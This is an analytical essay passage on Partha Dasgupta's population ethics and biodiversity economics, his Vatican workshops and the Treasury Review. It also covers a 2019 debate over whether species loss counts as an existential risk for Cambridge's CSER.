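The argument is weakest for people who are indifferent to posterity. According to step 4, someone who has no children and doesn't care whether anything they do survives would lose nothing. Dasgupta appeals to our "informed desires", so he could say that such people would care if they thought about it properly, but some probably wouldn't. For them, he would have to rely on the moral weight of possible people, which doesn't depend on what anyone wants.

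### Risks that people cause

Dasgupta also thinks extinction risks from our own actions have "greater moral gravity" than those we can't control. Nobody is to blame for a natural disaster like the one that killed the dinosaurs, which is practically inevitable over a long enough period, but people are responsible for a risk they could avoid by behaving differently. His examples in the Literary Hub extract are climate change and biodiversity loss. He doesn't mention AI there, although the same reasoning would apply to any technology people choose to build.

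The distinction between natural and human-caused extinction is about responsibility, since the loss is the same whether an asteroid or a war kills everyone. The distinction also blurs once people can prevent natural disasters, because a government that could deflect an asteroid and chose not to would be responsible for the result. It is therefore better to distinguish risks people can reduce from risks they can't.

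### Dasgupta's view and CSER's rationale

CSER gave two moral reasons for its flagship project. The centre argued that it "seems discriminatory to disregard" future generations, and that the end of civilisation would permanently remove the possibility of a good future.

Dasgupta gives future people's interests partial weight, which doesn't contradict either reason, because disregarding those interests would mean giving them no weight. CSER didn't claim that future people should count equally, which would have conflicted with his view. The discrimination argument also doesn't fit extinction well, because if humanity dies out there are no future people to discriminate against. It fits disasters that leave survivors in a ruined world better. The stronger reason to prevent extinction is the loss of a good future, which Dasgupta can accept as long as it is a loss from the standpoint of people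 alive now.

There is little evidence that CSER researchers adopted Dasgupta's theory, which depends on who already exists. Beard's 2019 paper on the repugnant conclusion, which CSER summarised in its report to the board that Dasgupta chaired, proposes a solution that depends instead on what lives contain. Parfit had suggested that the best things in life might matter more than any quantity of lesser goods. Beard objects that a life barely worth living could contain some of the best things, if it also contained enough suffering to cancel them out. To address this, Beard combines Parfit's idea with the claim that bad things weigh more heavily than many good ones.

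Beard and Kaczmarek's paper on discounting comes closest to adopting "Replacement". They use it as one of several reasons to care less about future well-being, and they thank Dasgupta for his feedback. But their own theory rests on a different idea, the fair distribution of care over time. Future people can get help from their ancestors as well as their contemporaries, while people today can't get help from the future, so we have more reason to look after each other.

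Beard and Kaczmarek conclude that discounting only slightly weakens the case for preventing extinction. They are right that extinction remains worse than a small reduction in future well-being, because it removes the whole future. But their conclusion is too strong if the discount compounds. At 1% a year, an endless future at today's level of well-being is worth only about as much as 100 undiscounted years, so the case for putting extinction prevention ahead of helping people now would be much weaker.

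Dasgupta had also developed the core of his theory long before he had any connection with the centre. In *Population, consumption and resources* (1997), he set out a "generation-relative ethics" and found that it could recommend a much smaller population than classical utilitarianism does. CSER may have influenced his wording more than his theory. His 2016 abstract refers to "human extinction", but by 2019 he had a chapter on "existential risks", and *The Economics of Biodiversity*, his 2021 review for the Treasury, has a section called "The Repugnance of Existential Risks".

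## Loss of species as a catastrophic risk

Species loss is the only specific risk on which CSER has said it took guidance from Dasgupta. Ó hÉigeartaigh told the Templeton World Charity Foundation that people are wiping out species faster than ever before without knowing how this will affect their own survival. He recalled a lecture at CSER by the biologist Paul Ehrlich, one of Dasgupta's co-authors, who compared the loss of species to removing rivets from a plane. Removing the first few has no effect, but eventually removing one more makes a wing fall off.

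The analogy between species and the rivets in a plane is a good reason to worry about extinctions even if nobody knows which species matter most. But it depends on everyone being on the same plane, and it doesn't show how many rivets the plane can lose. Dasgupta's economics is mainly about why people keep causing extinctions.

### Nature as capital

Dasgupta treats forests, fisheries, soils and the atmosphere as capital, like roads or factories. Each produces a yearly yield, such as timber or clean water. People can live off the yield indefinitely, but if they take more, they run down the stock. His fullest account is the Dasgupta Review, his 2021 report for the Treasury.

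People deplete nature partly because they rarely pay to use it. Shipping companies, cruise lines and fishing fleets use the high seas without charge, and the damage falls on everyone. Many governments make this worse by paying people to exploit nature. In *The Economics of Biodiversity*, Dasgupta puts these subsidies at $4–6 trillion a year, or 5–7% of the world's GDP.

If a developer destroys a wetland to build a shopping mall, national accounts include the mall as an investment but usually don't subtract the wetland. In *Human Impact on the Biosphere*, a chapter of the Review, Dasgupta cites estimates meant to correct for this. By these estimates, buildings, machines and other produced capital doubled per person between 1992 and 2014, while natural capital per person fell by nearly 40%.

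That second figure is a limited measure of species loss because, for lack of data, it covers only minerals, fossil fuels, farmland, forests and fish stocks. A country could lose most of its insects without affecting the total. The figure is also per person, and the world's population grew by about a third over the period, so the whole stock fell by roughly a fifth.

### Demand and regeneration

Dasgupta's central claim is that people use nature faster than it renews itself. He and his colleagues write this as the "Impact Inequality":

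Ny/α > G(S)

- N is the number of people.
- y is average income.
- α (alpha) is how efficiently the economy turns nature's goods and services into income, including how well it deals with waste.
- S is the stock of nature.
- G is how much of the stock regenerates each year, which depends on S.

The left side is humanity's yearly demand on nature, and the right side is what nature can supply without shrinking. Dasgupta cites an estimate that demand is 1.7 times supply, hence the claim that humanity needs 1.7 Earths. The Review's official summary gives 1.6. Wackernagel and Beyers made the estimate by working out how much land and sea people would need to meet their current demands sustainably. They gave more weight to productive areas. For example, marsh stores ten times as much carbon per square metre as temperate forest, so each square metre of it counts ten times as much for carbon storage.

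A simplified example shows why a constant level of overuse becomes more dangerous over time. Suppose the stock is 100 units and grows by 4% a year, and people take 6.8 units a year, which is 1.7 times the initial growth. The stock falls by 2.8 units in the first year and by more each year after that, because a smaller stock grows by less. After ten years 66 units are left, and the stock runs out in the 23rd year. The 4% is arbitrary, so this isn't a forecast.

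Changes in population, income, efficiency or the stock of nature could close the gap. Dasgupta doubts that greater efficiency would be enough. He calculated that if the world economy grew as the United Nations' development goals for 2030 imply, efficiency (α) would have to rise four to five times as fast as it has in recent decades. In a 2022 afterword to *The Economics of Biodiversity*, he called this "as unlikely a happening as I can imagine".

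Dasgupta calls adding up all of nature into one number, S, a "heroic (read impossible!)" feat. He uses the inequality to explain the problem, not to set policy. It shows that current demand can't continue forever, but not whether it will end in a slow decline or a sudden collapse.

### Tipping points and extinction in the Review

Many ecosystems absorb damage for a long time and then change abruptly. In *Biospheric Disruptions*, Dasgupta (2024) attributes such tipping points to non-linear natural processes, in which effects are out of proportion to their causes. In coastal waters, for example, fertiliser and sewage feed the growth of organic matter, and microbes use up the oxygen as they break it down. Once oxygen is low, the water often doesn't recover. The number of known low-oxygen coastal sites has risen from 50 to 500.

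According to the official summary of *The Economics of Biodiversity*, many ecosystems, from tropical forests to coral reefs, are already beyond repair or close to tipping points, with potentially "catastrophic consequences for our economies and well-being". The summary contains no prediction of human extinction.

Dasgupta is also careful about "planetary boundaries", limits scientists have proposed for nine natural processes. Four of the nine, including biodiversity and climate, are outside the safe range. But scientists set the boundaries short of any suspected tipping point, and some of the processes may not have one. Crossing a boundary therefore means higher risk but doesn't mean that a collapse has begun.

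The Review's figures for the extinction of other species are alarming. Species are dying out at 100 to 1,000 times the natural rate, and about 20% of species in well-studied groups could disappear within several decades. Biologists base such estimates partly on the relationship between the number of species and the area of their habitat:

number of species = c × area^β

Here c and β (beta) are constants that researchers fit to observations. Dasgupta uses the formula to estimate that destroying half of the remaining tropical forest would eliminate 650 (13%) of its 5,000 bird species. He says he set β at 0.25, but that value gives about 800 species (16%), and a 13% loss requires a β of 0.2. The difference matters little for his argument, but it shows how rough these estimates are.

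The Review comes closest to describing a threat to humanity in a scenario from Tim Littlewood of London's Natural History Museum. If everything in the oceans except microbes died, the disruption to nutrients and gases might cause a mass extinction on land worse than any before it. Dasgupta similarly warns that farming on land would stop working if all life in the soil disappeared. He does not give the probability of either loss.

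### The Vatican workshops

Dasgupta's work with the Vatican began in 2013, when he and the climate scientist Ramanathan came up with the idea of a conference over dinner, Senèze (2025) reports in *Veerabhadran Ramanathan, one of the inspirations behind "Laudato si"*. They organised it with Archbishop Roland Minnerath. The guests included the economists Joseph Stiglitz and Jeffrey Sachs, and CSER's co-founder Martin Rees, according to CSER's *Sustainable Humanity, Sustainable Nature*.

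The workshop ran from 2 to 6 May 2014, the dates given on the participants' statement, the Pontifical Academy of Sciences' *Stabilizing the Climate and Giving Energy Access to All* (2014). Some accounts date it to 2015, probably because the volume of its papers came out that year or because the Vatican held another climate conference on 28 April 2015.

The academies published a further statement, *Climate Change and the Common Good*, the day after that conference. In it, Dasgupta, Ramanathan and colleagues (2015), including Rees, warned that irreversible and catastrophic climate impacts were a real possibility by 2100, and asked whether "civilization as we know it" could last beyond this century. This is close to CSER's concerns, but the statement is mainly about climate change, with species loss as an aggravating factor.

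In its submission to the 2021 research assessment, the University of Cambridge made the larger claim that the workshop led to a report that "partly informed" *Laudato si'*, Pope Francis's 2015 encyclical (a formal letter on church teaching) about the environment. The claim needs independent support because the university had an interest in showing impact.

There is some evidence that the workshop influenced the encyclical. Yeo (2015), in *In-depth*, a report for Carbon Brief, quotes the botanist Peter Raven as saying that the workshop prompted the Vatican to start writing "in earnest". But Raven belonged to one of the academies that held the workshop, and none of the scientists Yeo approached could say exactly where the Pope had used their advice. The Vatican also had other sources, including an economist who had been attending its meetings on climate change since 2010. The workshop can't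 have been the origin of the encyclical, because Revkin (2014), in *Can Pope Help Sustain Humanity and Ecology*, wrote as it ended that the Pope was already working on a possible letter about the environment.

The workshop therefore probably did influence the encyclical, as one source among several. Cambridge cites the volume of workshop papers as the report, but its description of the report, published in April 2015 with Dasgupta as one of four corresponding authors, fits *Climate Change and the Common Good*. That statement is dated 29 April, and Yeo reports that the encyclical was largely finished by the day before. Drafts of the statement may have circulated earlier, but the published version came too late to have had much effect on the encyclical.

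Cambridge also says that Dasgupta spoke to the Pope after the workshop and encouraged him to talk about climate change. *Behind the Scenes With the Pope's Secret Science Committee*, a news feature that Endtime reposted, instead describes Ramanathan preparing a message for the Pope. Both men may have spoken to him.

The second workshop, on biological extinction, took place from 27 February to 1 March 2017, though the closing statement misprints the year as 2007. Dasgupta helped to organise it and presented its aims and conclusions. CSER's *Biological Extinction Workshop at the Vatican* (2017) calls him "Chair of CSER", so he already held the post two years before the centre's 2019 report.

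According to the Holy See Press Office's *Final communiqué of the seminar "Biological extinction"* (2017), the participants concluded that a quarter of all species may be in danger now and that as many as half could be gone by 2100. They expected "incalculable damage on our common prospects" unless people limited the losses. They also named *Laudato si'* as the inspiration for their meeting. Dasgupta, Raven and Anna McIvor published the papers as *Biological Extinction* in 2019.

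The pontifical academies ran both workshops. Dasgupta and Rees were long-standing members of the academies, which is a more likely reason for their involvement than their posts at the centre.

### From the workshops to the Review

Philip Hammond, then Chancellor of the Exchequer, commissioned the Review in spring 2019, while Dasgupta chaired CSER's board. Dasgupta told the Church Times, in *Partha Sarathi Dasgupta, Emeritus Professor of Economics* (2021), that he now saw he had been working up to the Review for more than 40 years.

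In his 2022 afterword, Dasgupta wrote that the papers from the Vatican's extinction workshop and his discussions with Raven had greatly influenced the Review. He took the introduction to one chapter, *How We Got to Where We Are*, from notes that Raven had prepared for the workshop. He credited the Review's main ideas to articles he had written with economists and ecologists, including Ehrlich. He didn't mention CSER in this account.

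### The 2019 dispute

CSER announced Dasgupta's appointment in a report on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do as much good as they can. A reader asked what biodiversity and economic growth had to do with existential risk. When CSER's Haydn Belfield replied that ecosystem collapse contributes to it, a critic asked how, and gave several reasons to think the risk was negligible:

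- The world had thousands fewer genera (groups of related species) in the Eocene, tens of millions of years ago, yet new species flourished.
- There is little evidence that ecosystems collapse suddenly. If damage is gradual, people have time to notice and respond.
- The benefits of ecosystems are mostly local. Polynesian settlers wiped out many species in Hawaii, but this hardly affected anywhere else.

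The Eocene comparison is weak, because there were no farms then that had to feed billions of people. The Hawaii example is better. In Ehrlich's analogy, humanity may have many planes, and if one crashes, people on the others can learn from it.

The critic also pointed out that Belfield had cited a paper that contradicts him. Peter Kareiva and Valerie Carranza, conservation scientists who had presented the paper at a CSER conference, doubted that species loss is an existential risk. They accepted that losing 90% of species might be apocalyptic, but said nobody predicts this. Losing half is plausible, but the number of species in any one place often stays about the same because newcomers replace those that disappear. They questioned how the global loss would end civilisation if local ecosystems keep their number of species. Experiments show that plots with fewer species can be less productive,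 but the studies are small and the effects modest.

Ó hÉigeartaigh, by then a co-director of CSER, leaned towards Kareiva and Carranza's view himself and agreed that there was little evidence of sudden collapses. A CSER project reviewing the question had struggled to find enough data. He said the centre had no position on how far species loss contributes to existential risk, and he knew of nobody there who thought it a direct threat to human survival. The subject was a small part of CSER's work, and the professor leading that part didn't depend on the centre's grants. Ó hÉigeartaigh still thought researchers shouldn't ignore a change that was unprecedented in human history and might interact with other dangers.

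The sharper disagreement was about politics. The critic argued that Dasgupta's influence was a drawback, because politicians have limited attention for existential risk and he might distract them from larger threats. Another reader added that caveats wouldn't help, since policymakers would still be focusing on the wrong problem.

Ó hÉigeartaigh replied that attention isn't a fixed quantity. He said the government already planned to work on biodiversity, and Dasgupta's reputation would help the whole field. He also expected Dasgupta to present the subject as in his earlier work, not as a direct threat of extinction.

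He was largely right about the presentation, judging by the Review's official summary. His argument about attention is also persuasive, because if Dasgupta had refused the job, Hammond would probably have asked another economist to write about biodiversity, not about AI or engineered pandemics. The benefit to CSER's reputation is harder to establish, because ministers could admire the Review without knowing that its author chaired a centre for existential risk.

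### Species loss as a risk factor

Belfield's reply to the critic was that ecosystem collapse might be a "risk factor", something that makes other catastrophes more likely or more damaging. A fuller version of his argument goes like this:

1. People depend on ecosystems for food, water and protection from floods and disease. Dasgupta argues that many of these services depend on one another, so serious damage to one disrupts the rest.
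2. Ecosystems that lose species tend to become less resilient, so the same drought or heatwave does more harm.
3. If several important regions suffer at once, food prices rise everywhere and governments have fewer resources to help.
4. Hungry and unstable countries are more likely to fight and less able to control a pandemic or a dangerous technology.
5. After a nuclear war or some other disaster, survivors would need working soils and fisheries to rebuild.

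This argument partly answers Kareiva and Carranza because it doesn't require species loss to kill everyone. It also weakens their point about local species numbers. If the same few species replace the lost ones everywhere, each region may keep as many species as before, but the regions become more alike. A single pest or disease could then affect many regions.

Even a small effect could matter. Suppose, for illustration, that other threats carry a 10% chance of existential catastrophe this century, and that widespread ecosystem collapse would raise it to 11%. If the chance of such a collapse is one in five, species loss adds 0.2 percentage points to the total risk. A direct threat of that size would interest CSER.

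The critic replied that every serious political and economic problem weakens societies in a similar way, and that he had seen no evidence that species loss was among the worst. This is a fair objection. The risk-factor argument is a good reason to study ecosystem collapse, but not a good reason for governments to put it ahead of other risks until someone estimates the size of the effect.

### Evidence of ecosystem collapse

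Evidence for sudden collapses is the part of the dispute where new research could change the conclusion. *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026) sets out the standard mechanism in a simple model:

dx/dt = f(x, ν)

Here x is the state of the ecosystem, such as the amount of living coral, and ν (nu) is an outside condition, such as temperature. The equation gives how fast x changes. A stable ecosystem is like a ball at the bottom of a valley, which rolls back after a small push. As ν changes, the valley can become shallower until it disappears, and the ball rolls into another valley. Restoring the old temperature may not return the ecosystem to its earlier state.

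A model can only show that this behavior is possible. If real ecosystems do behave like this, the critic was too confident that people would have time to learn. An ecosystem can look healthy while becoming less able to recover from disturbance, and by the time the damage is obvious, it may be too late to reverse.

Global Tipping Points' *Introduction* (2023) reports field evidence of tipping points in lakes, coastal waters, marine food webs, rangelands and forests. These are local or regional, and the idea that collapses could spread across large parts of a continent rests mainly on models. Tipping points can also be hard to observe, which may be why CSER had trouble finding data for its own review.

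Coral reefs are now the clearest large-scale case. The follow-up *Global Tipping Points Report 2025* concluded that warm-water reefs are already passing their tipping point, which its central estimate puts at 1.2°C of global warming, and the world has warmed by about 1.4°C. Losing these reefs would be a disaster for many coastal communities, but people elsewhere could still feed themselves.

The case for sudden regional collapses is therefore stronger than it was in 2019, but the case for species loss as a direct cause of human extinction is still weak. If several major food-producing regions collapsed within a few years of each other, this could cause a global catastrophe short of extinction. How likely that is depends on whether one collapse makes others more likely, and on how well trade and food reserves would make up for the lost food.
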